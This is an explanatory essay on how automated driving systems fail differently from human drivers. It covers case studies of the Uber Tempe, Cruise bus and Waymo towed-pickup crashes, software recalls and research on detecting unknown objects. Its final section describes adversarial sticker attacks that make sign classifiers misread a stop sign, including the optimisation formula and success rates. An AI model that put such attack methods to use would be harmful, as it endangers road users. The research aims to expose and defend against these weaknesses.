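# Failures of automated driving that human drivers do not share, and how cautiously to deploy

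## What it means for a driving failure to have no human counterpart

An automated vehicle is a car or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. In some, nobody sits at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, and the Chinese company Baidu runs a similar service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan and other cities (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). Millions of other cars, most of them privately owned, have software that steers and brakes while a driver supervises.

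A machine driver may crash less often than people do on average and still fail in ways that people do not. In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement that Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and that the company would file a recall over how the cars behaved around stopped school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The kind of failure can still matter when total harm falls, because an average describes the software, streets and fleet that produced it. If a new fault can appear in every car on the same day, last year's average is a weaker guide to next month than it would be for human drivers, which may be a reason to release such systems more slowly.

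### How the software drives, and who is responsible

Suppose a car is about to turn left at a junction, across oncoming traffic. Its cameras, and in many vehicles also radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), supply a stream of data. Perception finds and identifies the objects in that data, such as a green light, an oncoming van and a cyclist waiting at the kerb. Prediction forecasts how each object will move over the next few seconds. The van will probably carry straight on and the cyclist will probably stay put. Planning then chooses the car's path and speed, here to wait for the van and turn behind it. The software repeats these steps many times a second, and an early mistake carries into the later steps. If perception labels the cyclist as a signpost, prediction will forecast that the cyclist won't move, and planning may take the car close past them.

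Human drivers do much the same things at a junction as automated systems. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, sorts drivers' mistakes under nearly the same headings: sensing, predicting, planning and execution, plus incapacitation (drink, drugs, illness or sleep).

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, with no human watching, within set conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times in which the system has approval to drive. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. The engineering body SAE classifies this kind of assistance as Level 2 and automated driving systems as Levels 3 to 5. SAE Update (2022) states that at the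 lower levels "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals.

Humans can still be involved when a robotaxi drives with "no human watching". Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance staff, who respond to a vehicle's queries or confirm its proposed action. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who flew fighters for the US Navy and later advised the US road safety regulator, argues in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that truly self-driving cars therefore do not yet exist.

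Ownership also affects how much control a developer has over the cars and how much it learns about crashes. In a company-operated fleet, the developer owns and runs the vehicles and can restrict or withdraw them at once. A customer fleet consists of privately owned cars that supply driving data to the developer and receive successive software releases. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that cars with Level 2 assistance generally belong to private owners, so a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Some manufacturers receive crash data over the air almost immediately and others receive very little, so raw counts of reported crashes are a poor way to compare them.

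When a fault is found, the usual US response is a software recall, in which the company files a safety defect report with NHTSA and fixes the problem with an update or a limit on operation, without bringing any car to a workshop. The legal basis predates the robotaxi services. In a bulletin, NHTSA (2016) took the view that software and software updates are motor vehicle equipment, that manufacturers must therefore report safety defects in them, and that where the root cause of a hazard is known, a defect exists even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, before the agency steps in, according to NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*.

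Waymo's school bus filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), shows how little a software recall can resemble a traditional one. Every affected car had the update two weeks before Waymo decided to hold a recall, and Waymo sent no letters because it owned all the cars. For privately owned cars, the manufacturer must still write to each owner by first-class mail, even after an over-the-air fix is complete, as Bloomberg Law explains. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the word "recall" for such updates "anachronistic and just flat wrong" in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted. That is a fair point about vocabulary, but the filing is useful because it puts the fault, the software versions and the dates on the public record, which a silent update would not do. Waymo made two more such filings in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, as Sinkewicz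 reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026).

### A test that looks at the cause

A driving failure has no human counterpart if its cause does not occur in attentive, sober human drivers, even if they sometimes cause the same outcome. To apply this definition, one traces the event back to the step that went wrong, regardless of what the car hit, and asks whether such a driver, seeing the same scene, could have gone wrong at that step for the same reason.

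Outcomes alone do little to distinguish automated driving failures from human ones. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) list many incidents, including a robotaxi that collided with a fire truck and one that drove into wet concrete, and then concede that human drivers make every kind of error on the list.

In June 2022, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was turning left when an oncoming Toyota Prius hit it, injuring passengers in both cars. By outcome, this was a very ordinary collision. Cummings's IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* draws on a report by the car safety expert Michael Woon to explain the cause. The Cruise car had chosen a feasible path, but it braked hard halfway through the turn and stopped in the middle of the junction because its software had predicted that the Prius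 would turn, which was physically impossible at the Prius's speed. A frightened person might well freeze halfway through a turn, but it is much harder to imagine an attentive person expecting a fast car to make an impossible turn. The test therefore separates the stop, which has a human counterpart, from the prediction behind it, which does not. Mixed failures like this are probably more common than failures in which every part has a human counterpart or none does.

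The comparison is with an attentive, sober driver rather than the average one because a drunk or sleeping driver can miss anything. If the comparison included such drivers, almost no machine failure would count as different. Waymo has used a similar standard. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, and bases the model's response times on people who were watching the road when a conflict arose. Many real drivers fall short of this standard, so the comparison can sort failures by kind but cannot establish whether the system is safer than human drivers in general.

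In simulation the two kinds turn up side by side. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) put eight autopilots through merges, crossings and similar scenarios. All eight sometimes overestimated their chance of getting through before an approaching vehicle, which people do every day. The four AI-based autopilots also produced safety failures that the study classes as irrational, in one or two scenario types each and in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases. The study checks for this by adding traffic that ought to make no difference. One autopilot merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind it, at 45 metres, the autopilot waited for both to pass. (A nervous learner might do that too, so "irrational" is perhaps a strong word for this example.)

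### Four differences from human error

Driving software can misidentify what a person would recognise at a glance. It is trained on labelled images, and it may give an object that resembles none of them a wrong label, or a label that keeps changing, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A person may not recognise a strange object on the road either, but can usually tell that it is solid and in the way. The software can also detect an obstacle where there is none, and Cummings mentions cars that brake for a shadow.

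An automated system can also fail to detect that its own sensing is impaired. A driver with low sun in their eyes knows that they cannot see, and most people slow down. A camera under the same glare still delivers an image, and unless engineers have built in a check for degraded sensors, the software will process that image like any other. With driver assistance, the person at the wheel is supposed to catch the problem but may not know there is one. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews research on such "silent failures", including an experiment in which lane-keeping stopped working without warning. Drivers who were busy with another task reacted more slowly and strayed out of lane more often. Koopman and Widen point out that safety engineering has often relied on a human operator to stay within the operating conditions, much as a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Without a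 driver, the car itself has to detect that it has left those conditions and respond safely.

When one person misreads a junction, the next driver will usually read it correctly, but cars that run the same software also share its faults. Waymo's school bus filing lists 3,067 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which have the defect. This is called correlated failure, where the same fault appears in many vehicles because they run the same software or meet the same condition. According to the explanation that Koopman and Widen cite, one such condition arose when a concert overloaded a mobile phone network and left a group of robotaxis stranded on a street unrelated to the event. Human drivers can also fail together, as when fog causes a fifty-car pile-up or a badly signed exit misleads drivers all day, but the common factor is then the road or the weather, and the drivers still differ in how they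 respond.

Lastly, an automated system's driving can change overnight, whereas human driving changes slowly, with practice, age or illness. A software update can cause a regression, meaning that the system now does wrongly something it used to do correctly. Waymo traced its school bus violations to a single release, dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions and so triggered an older feature in the wrong circumstances. Four years earlier, *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (Hart, 2021), by a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, had named unintended consequences of new software as a challenge for the industry. Updates can also deliver repairs quickly. Waymo's intended fix reached the whole fleet in twelve days, faster than anyone could retrain three thousand human drivers.

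### The objection from human error, and the 94% figure

Human drivers, however, have failures of their own. They look without seeing, misjudge gaps and panic, and they drink, text and get tired, which machines do not. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) breaks down the driver errors that came last before a crash. About 41% were failures of recognition, such as distraction or not looking properly; 33% were bad decisions, such as speeding or misjudging a gap; 11% were poor control of the car; and 7% mostly involved sleep. A report on human failures that have no machine counterpart would be much longer than this one, and nearly 40,000 people die on US roads each year.

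Much of this reply is right. Attentive people do sometimes look straight at a motorcycle and pull out in front of it, so misreading the road differs between human drivers and automated systems only in degree. The reply also answers anyone who thinks a strange failure is worse than a familiar one simply because it is strange. But it falls short on correlated failure and regression. These affect how far a good record will carry over to the next release or city, and a list of human weaknesses does not help us predict that.

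Advocates often cite a figure from the same NHTSA document to make the reply sound conclusive. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) repeats it in its usual form, that 94% of vehicle crashes "are due to human error". Advocates infer that removing the driver would prevent 94% of crashes.

In a NHTSA survey, investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and normally assigned each one a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown. NHTSA adds that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Poor lighting or a badly designed bend may have come earlier in the chain, and would still be there for an automated vehicle.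 The 94% figure therefore does not show that removing human drivers would prevent that share of crashes. The survey also contains no information about the errors that the systems replacing those drivers will make.

IIHS examined more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey to estimate how many would disappear if every car drove itself but took the same risks as people do. About a third would, with sensing errors alone accounting for 23% and incapacitation for 10%. Even that assumes perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. The other two thirds involved prediction, decisions or control, and would disappear only if developers programmed the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Developers can do that at least partly, since software can keep to a speed limit. Automated cars could therefore prevent more than a third of the crashes, but the result suggests that the benefit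 depends on design choices and can't be inferred from the 94%.

### Cummings's argument about where the error goes

Cummings criticises the 94% figure on the same grounds. She also argues that automation moves human error from the end of a chain of events, where the driver made it, to the beginning, where people write the software. Her examples include a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in 2021 and a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in 2022. She calls such errors latent, and therefore much harder to mitigate. A software fault can go unnoticed until the vehicle reaches a particular street that triggers it, whereas a driver's lapse becomes apparent within seconds.

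"Coding" should be read broadly here. Much of a modern system's behaviour comes from training data, so the human error may lie in which examples the developers collected or which tests they ran. A developer who finds a latent error can also correct it permanently, whereas no one has found a permanent fix for human inattention. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings rejects a ban or even a pause, but she wants regulators to set operating boundaries and does not want companies to police themselves.

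She also claims that these failures are hard to predict. Developers cannot model every possibility, and a car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the angle of the sun has changed. In IEEE Spectrum she compares this with a chatbot whose reply changes when someone reorders the words in a prompt. Her example of an unanticipated failure is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. Experts at first blamed human drivers for following too closely. In Physics Today, answering a question about generative AI, she describes neural networks as nondeterministic by design and says that the same question typed twice into a chatbot gets two different answers. That argument would be weaker if applied to cars. A chatbot's answers vary largely because it is built to select words partly at random, and driving software need not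 work that way. Her claim about cars only requires that they be sensitive to small changes in the scene.

Hart writes that automation in airliners has seldom broken down, and that it is much more likely to cause trouble in circumstances its designers did not foresee. When an airliner came down on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had damaged both engines, the pilots tried to raise the nose before touching the water, but a feature that damps an unwanted flight motion held the nose lower than they wanted. The aircraft hit the water harder than it should have. The feature was working as designed, but its designers had hardly expected a landing on water. Hart doubts that laboratories or test tracks can reproduce the variety of real streets well enough to find all such gaps in driving software. He concludes that driverless cars have to be proven on public roads, and that some will crash in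 the process.

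## Misread objects: a pedestrian with a bicycle, an articulated bus and a towed pickup

Uber was testing its software on public roads in this way when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. Five years later a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a bus in San Francisco, and in December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The later collisions injured nobody. In all three cities the car's sensors had detected the object before the collision, but the software misjudged what it was or where it would go next.

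### Tempe, March 2018

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was on its second lap of a test route, travelling at about 44 mph, with one Uber employee at the wheel to supervise. Herzberg had left the median and was pushing a bicycle across the road, from the car's left to its right, at a place with no crosswalk.

The car did not slow for her because of how Uber's software predicted movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the process. The software labelled every object it perceived as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It usually assigned the object a goal based on that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would have the goal of continuing along that lane. The software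 then combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the record of where the sensors had already found it, to generate a likely path.

Whenever the label changed, however, the software discarded the object's history and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. It assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement.

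Uber gave the investigators the car's data, from which they reconstructed the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; no response |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
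| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new label | No new prediction | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

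The changing labels caused two problems. Each change erased the record of Herzberg's steady walk across the road, and the software could not tell from a single position that she was moving. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software assigned her the wrong goal, because vehicles and cyclists normally travel along a lane and she was crossing it at a right angle. Keeping the history might therefore not have been enough by itself. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was already partly in the car's lane, but the software labeled her "other" and treated her as stationary, and it planned to pass on her right, the direction she was walking.

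A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would just about have given the car enough room to stop. Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By rough arithmetic, a stop from 44 mph within those limits takes a little over 40 metres, and the car was still about 46 metres away.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer stop the car in time within its braking limits, so it began a one-second pause that Uber called action suppression. Uber had programmed this pause into any emergency that needed harder braking than the limits allowed, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although nothing told the operator that it had begun. If full permitted braking could still prevent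 the collision after the pause, the car would brake. If not, it would only sound an alert and begin to slow gently, which meant that the software braked least in the most dangerous emergencies.

That design relied almost entirely on the operator. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but its data showed no interaction around the time of the crash. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn, and it rarely used its recordings to check on operators.

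The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. It did not list the labelling fault as either. Investigators expected a system under development to have faults, and asked who should have contained them. This makes sense for an accident inquiry, but someone who reads only the probable cause could mistake the crash for an ordinary case of distracted driving.

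The Volvo XC90 came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Volvo's braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse, but even a partial reduction from 39 mph could have mattered a great deal.

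Uber changed the faulty rules so that the software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the pause and let the car brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision. It also kept Volvo's braking switched on and put a second person back in the car. When Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, the car labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and did not hit her. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it already knew. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so it had hardly tried the repairs in traffic like that on the road where she died.

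### San Francisco, March 2023

An articulated bus has two sections with a flexible joint between them. On 23 March 2023, one pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car, whose sensors could at first detect both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, and the Cruise car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, damaging the car's front fender.

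Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) traced the collision to prediction. The software had inferred that the front section, which the car could no longer see, was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* added that the car had correctly recognised that the bus could bend. The car then responded to the predicted movement of the front section when it should have responded to the actual movement of the rear section, directly ahead of it.

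Cummings gave a different account in IEEE Spectrum. She wrote that the model estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus, and rejected lidar data that had correctly detected it. She treats the crash as a case of model drift, where a model becomes less accurate because the world no longer resembles its training data, as when a fleet moves to a city with different buses. Cruise's explanation is probably safer to rely on, since it comes from a formal defect report and sets out the exact conditions. In both accounts, the software gave an expectation more weight than a good measurement, but the accounts imply different remedies. If Cummings is right, developers could have prevented the crash by teaching the model about articulated buses. In Cruise's account, the software already had the correct category, and that led to the error.

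Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days and said that its tests indicated the same error would not recur. It also called the problem exceptionally rare, citing over a million driverless miles without another such collision. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Cruise introduced the fault in a release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and miles driven before then can't show how often the fault would cause a collision. Earlier versions may well have handled the bus correctly, but Cruise did not say. The repaired software was on the road for only about seven months, since Cruise withdrew its driverless cars that October after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

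### Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup was angled partly into the traffic lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, and the damage was minor.

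A towed vehicle normally swings in behind the one pulling it. This pickup did not, because the wheels of its rearmost axle were turned to one side. On a pickup going backwards, these are the front wheels, which steer. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could mispredict the pickup's movement because it was persistently both at an angle to the tow truck and out of line with it. Waymo did not disclose the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would fall into line behind the truck and so clear the lane, or that it would drive off in the direction its bonnet was pointing.

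One low-speed scrape with a badly towed pickup would mean little, but a second shows how much the errors of two cars with the same software depend on each other. Suppose that one human driver in a thousand would have clipped that pickup. After one driver hits it, the chance that the next will is still about one in a thousand, because the next driver is a different person. The chance that both hit it is therefore about one in a million. (In practice it would be a little higher, since the pickup was in a bad place for everybody.) If two cars run the same software, a collision by the first is strong evidence that the second will also hit the pickup when it meets the same scene.

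Waymo offered the reassurance that such a combination of vehicles is exceptionally rare. Rarity limits how often the fleet meets a strange object, but the number of cars that hit it depends on how many pass before someone intervenes. Waymo evidently could not work out what had happened and keep its other cars away within several minutes. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and the school bus recall two years later covered about seven times as many, so more than two Waymo cars might now meet a similar pickup on a busy route.

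Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024, about a month after they happened. Waymo said in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that it had rigorously tested the update and that the update had not interrupted its ride service. Cars with the old software therefore kept carrying passengers for some weeks while Waymo knew of the fault. That was probably a defensible choice, given the low speeds and the low odds of meeting another such pickup, though Waymo owns its whole fleet and could have kept the cars off the road until they were updated.

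Outsiders can't easily tell whether the fix has held. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so the fault may have been in the fleet for as long as 21 months before the collisions revealed it. Even without a fix, the cars might have driven another 21 months without a third collision. For a fault this rare, a clean road record is weak evidence that the fix works. Waymo's simulations are better evidence, but they are private.

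### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

All of these objects were ordinary. Uber's software had labels for pedestrians and for bicycles, but a woman walking beside a bicycle looked partly like each and moved like a pedestrian. The bus was a single vehicle whose two sections could move like separate vehicles, and the pickup was facing the wrong way as it was towed. Developers can collect plenty of examples of each common object, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects. A list of 20 labels gives 190 possible pairs, not counting different angles or which object is towing the other.

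A standard classifier copes badly with such cases because it has to choose from its list. It calculates a score for each known category and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Unless the developers have added an "unknown" option, something that fits no category still gets the name of one. The choice also leans towards whatever was common in training. *ProOOD* makes this point about models that map the occupied space around a car. *ProOOD* (2026) reports that when rare classes make up less than 2% of the training samples, the models tend to assign ambiguous regions to the dominant categories. (People can also bring about misreadings on purpose, for instance by altering a road sign.)

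A wrong label does harm mainly when later steps cannot correct for it. In Tempe they could not, because the system used the label both to predict the object's goal and to decide whether to keep its history. In San Francisco the label was right, but the system associated the wrong pattern of movement with it. Waymo has disclosed too little about Phoenix to be certain, but its word "persistently" suggests something similar. The pickup kept failing to follow the truck, and the prediction was still wrong when the car reached the pickup.

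A prediction system should use an object's label to estimate what the object may do, and abandon that estimate when the observed track contradicts it. Extrapolating from movement alone would be a mistake, because labels carry information that movement lacks. A parked car and a child at the kerb are both stationary, but a driver should treat them very differently. Uber's redesign roughly follows this approach, since it uses both the object's possible goals and all its previous positions. Cruise and Waymo have not published enough about their repairs to show whether they changed how they weigh labels against movement in general, or only for articulated buses and pickups towed at an angle.

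Rarity also explains less of the Tempe crash than it might seem to. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies. Yet its software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Better training data might have made the label more stable, but the missing goal and the lost tracking history were design decisions that someone could have questioned by reviewing the design.

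### What an attentive person could have got wrong

Herzberg wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car, so even an attentive driver might have noticed her late and might at first have taken her for something else. She becomes visible on the dashcam recording only about 2 seconds before the impact, but the recording makes the scene look darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 194 metres away, though that officer was looking for a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the operator had a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been attentive.

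A human driver might therefore also see Herzberg late or misidentify her, but would not forget her earlier movement after deciding she was something else. A driver who thinks "a cart, no, a bicycle, no, someone walking" has been watching one thing cross the road all along, and may well brake before deciding what it is. People do lose track of objects when their view is interrupted, for example when a cyclist disappears behind a door pillar or when they glance at a mirror, but changing their mind about what an object is doesn't interrupt their view.

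The one-second pause is less clearly a failure that human drivers do not share, since a surprised driver also needs about a second, often more, to get a foot on the brake. The software's response after the pause has no obvious human equivalent. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard once a collision was certain, whereas a person would generally brake hard anyway.

Running into the back of a bus is a typical human crash, usually caused by looking elsewhere or following too closely. A driver may also reasonably assume that a queue of traffic is moving when its front is out of sight. But an attentive driver who sees the back of the bus getting closer will react to it, whatever the front is doing. The cause that Cruise reported does not match anything such a driver would do.

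The Phoenix collisions are the least certain of the three examples of a failure that human drivers don't share. A careful person could also misjudge the gap and scrape a pickup that sticks out sideways from the next lane. But Waymo attributes the contact to a wrong forecast of the pickup's movement, and a person who had followed the pickup for a few seconds would have seen that it was staying crooked. It is unclear how long either car had the pickup in view, so the comparison with a human driver is tentative for each collision. The repeated error is easier to distinguish from human error, because human drivers do not share software that can give them all the same mistake.

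### Whether newer methods reduce such errors

Researchers have put much effort into overcoming detectors' reliance on a fixed list of labels. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) notes that standard detectors are still limited to the categories in their training data, and proposes a more efficient way to pick out unknown objects, such as fallen cargo, from the background. The hard part is doing this without mistaking much of the background for objects.

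The best recent measurement on real roads shows how hard it is to detect unfamiliar objects. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 driving scenes with a lidar and six cameras, in clear and cloudy weather, at night, and in rain and snow. Of these scenes, 33 contained objects such as ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and fallen signs. The researchers trained models on only 19 familiar classes, then had them score every lidar point (each spot where the laser had hit something) for how likely it was to belong to an unknown object. To catch 95% of the unknown points, the best method, LIDO, also flagged 32.66% of the points on familiar things such as roads, buildings and cars. Another model was more accurate than LIDO among the points it scored as most suspicious, but it caught 95% of the unknown points only by flagging every familiar point as well.

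Yan and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which divides the number of correctly flagged points by the number that were either flagged or truly unknown. A perfect detector would score 100%. LIDO scored 1.07%, or about 92 mistaken points for every correct one, presumably most of them false alarms. The score is so low partly because unknown objects are small, averaging about 300 points per frame in the test scenes, so even a modest error rate on everything else produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Adding cameras to the lidar helped the models recognise familiar things in familiar settings but did not consistently help with unknown ones. Uber's engineers had faced the same trade-off between detecting hazards and avoiding false alarms when they delayed braking to avoid false alarms.

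These research models had modest training data and processed one frame at a time. A robotaxi company has far more data, and its software can check whether a suspicious cluster of points is still there a tenth of a second later, which ought to remove many false alarms. The percentages are therefore not error rates for cars in service, but they do suggest that nobody should assume a car will reliably detect unknown objects, especially if it has no lidar.

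Even a perfect detector of unknown objects would have done little to prevent these three collisions. Cruise's software had identified the bus correctly, and a pickup is a familiar object. Uber's software repeatedly labelled Herzberg as unknown, which made matters worse because it treated unknown objects as stationary. Some researchers have recognised that an "unknown" label alone is of limited use. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, built a detector that also estimates the broad type of an unknown object, since a car should give way to an unknown animal but steer around unknown debris. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) trains a detector to label objects as harmful or harmless regardless of what they are, although its data came from a simulator. Either approach could give the planner more useful information, but the car would still need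 to predict where the object is going. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) concludes that the relationship between methods for detecting unknown objects and practical driving scenarios "remains unexplored".

End-to-end driving goes further by removing the hand-over of labels. One large model turns camera images into a path, so there need be no step where relabelling an object erases its tracking history. Some versions build on a vision-language model, whose training on huge numbers of captioned images may have included many of people pushing bicycles. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on hazards outside the training labels, describes such general models as promising for this reason. In principle, the end-to-end approach removes the mechanism behind the Tempe crash, but the model could still learn a similar shortcut from its data, and that would be harder to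 find than a written rule.

Waymo's test set for models of this kind, *WOD-E2E* (2025), contains 4,021 segments of driving chosen for situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. Human raters scored several possible paths for the car in each situation. According to *dVLM-AD* (2025), a model's path earns the full score of a rated path if it stays within set distances of that path, sideways and lengthwise, and the score falls as it strays further. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that models without language predict paths with steady accuracy on this set, while the results of models that add language vary more, with some doing well on both accuracy and the raters' score.

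It is hard to infer from these scores whether the model would have avoided the three collisions. The tests are open loop, so the model proposes a path but never drives it, and nobody sees whether it would correct a bad forecast as the gap closed. The average score over thousands of rare situations could also improve while every copy of the model still failed on a particular combination, such as a pickup being towed at an angle. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives some reason for caution. It used closed-loop simulation, where the model's choices affect what happens next, and found that irrelevant traffic sometimes disrupted the AI-based autopilots. That fault is different from Uber's, and a model without labels could have it.

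## Altered signs and projected images: errors that can be caused on purpose

People can also deliberately cause automated cars to misread the road. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a 2021 essay by Steve Shwartz, gives two examples. Small changes to a speed limit sign made a machine learning system read 35 mph as 85 mph, and coloured stickers on the road made Tesla's Autopilot follow a lane that did not exist. Shwartz writes that the changes "fooled cars but did not fool people". If this were generally true of cars in service, it would be one of the clearest failures that human drivers do not share, but the experiments only partly support it.

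### How a readable sign gets the wrong label

An image classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Training divides all possible lists into regions, one for each label, and the boundaries between regions may not be where a person would put them. Each number affects the result slightly, so small changes to thousands of them, all favouring the wrong label, can move a picture from "stop" to "speed limit 45" while it looks much the same to a person. Dirt and rain also change the numbers, but more or less at random, so the effects largely cancel out.

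Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, express the search for such a change as follows:

minimise H(x + δ, x), subject to f(x + δ) = y*

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change added to it, and H measures how far the altered picture is from the original. f is the classifier, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign the label y*. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

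### Stickers on a stop sign

A car photographs a sign from many positions as it approaches, so Eykholt and colleagues looked for a single change that would cause errors across different distances, angles and lighting. They printed it as black and white stickers that resembled graffiti and put them on a real stop sign. They built two classifiers to test it on, one trained on 17 common types of US sign and the other mainly on German signs. Both were over 90% accurate on ordinary test pictures.

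The researchers photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. The US classifier labelled it a speed limit of 45 in every photograph. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of them. Without the stickers, it labelled the sign correctly in every picture. The other classifier labelled the stickered sign a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

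These tests were easier than a real attack because the researchers had full access to the classifiers and cropped each picture by hand to show little but the sign. With a partly random crop, the classifiers gave the intended wrong label in 70% and 60% of cases, though they gave some wrong label in at least 90%.

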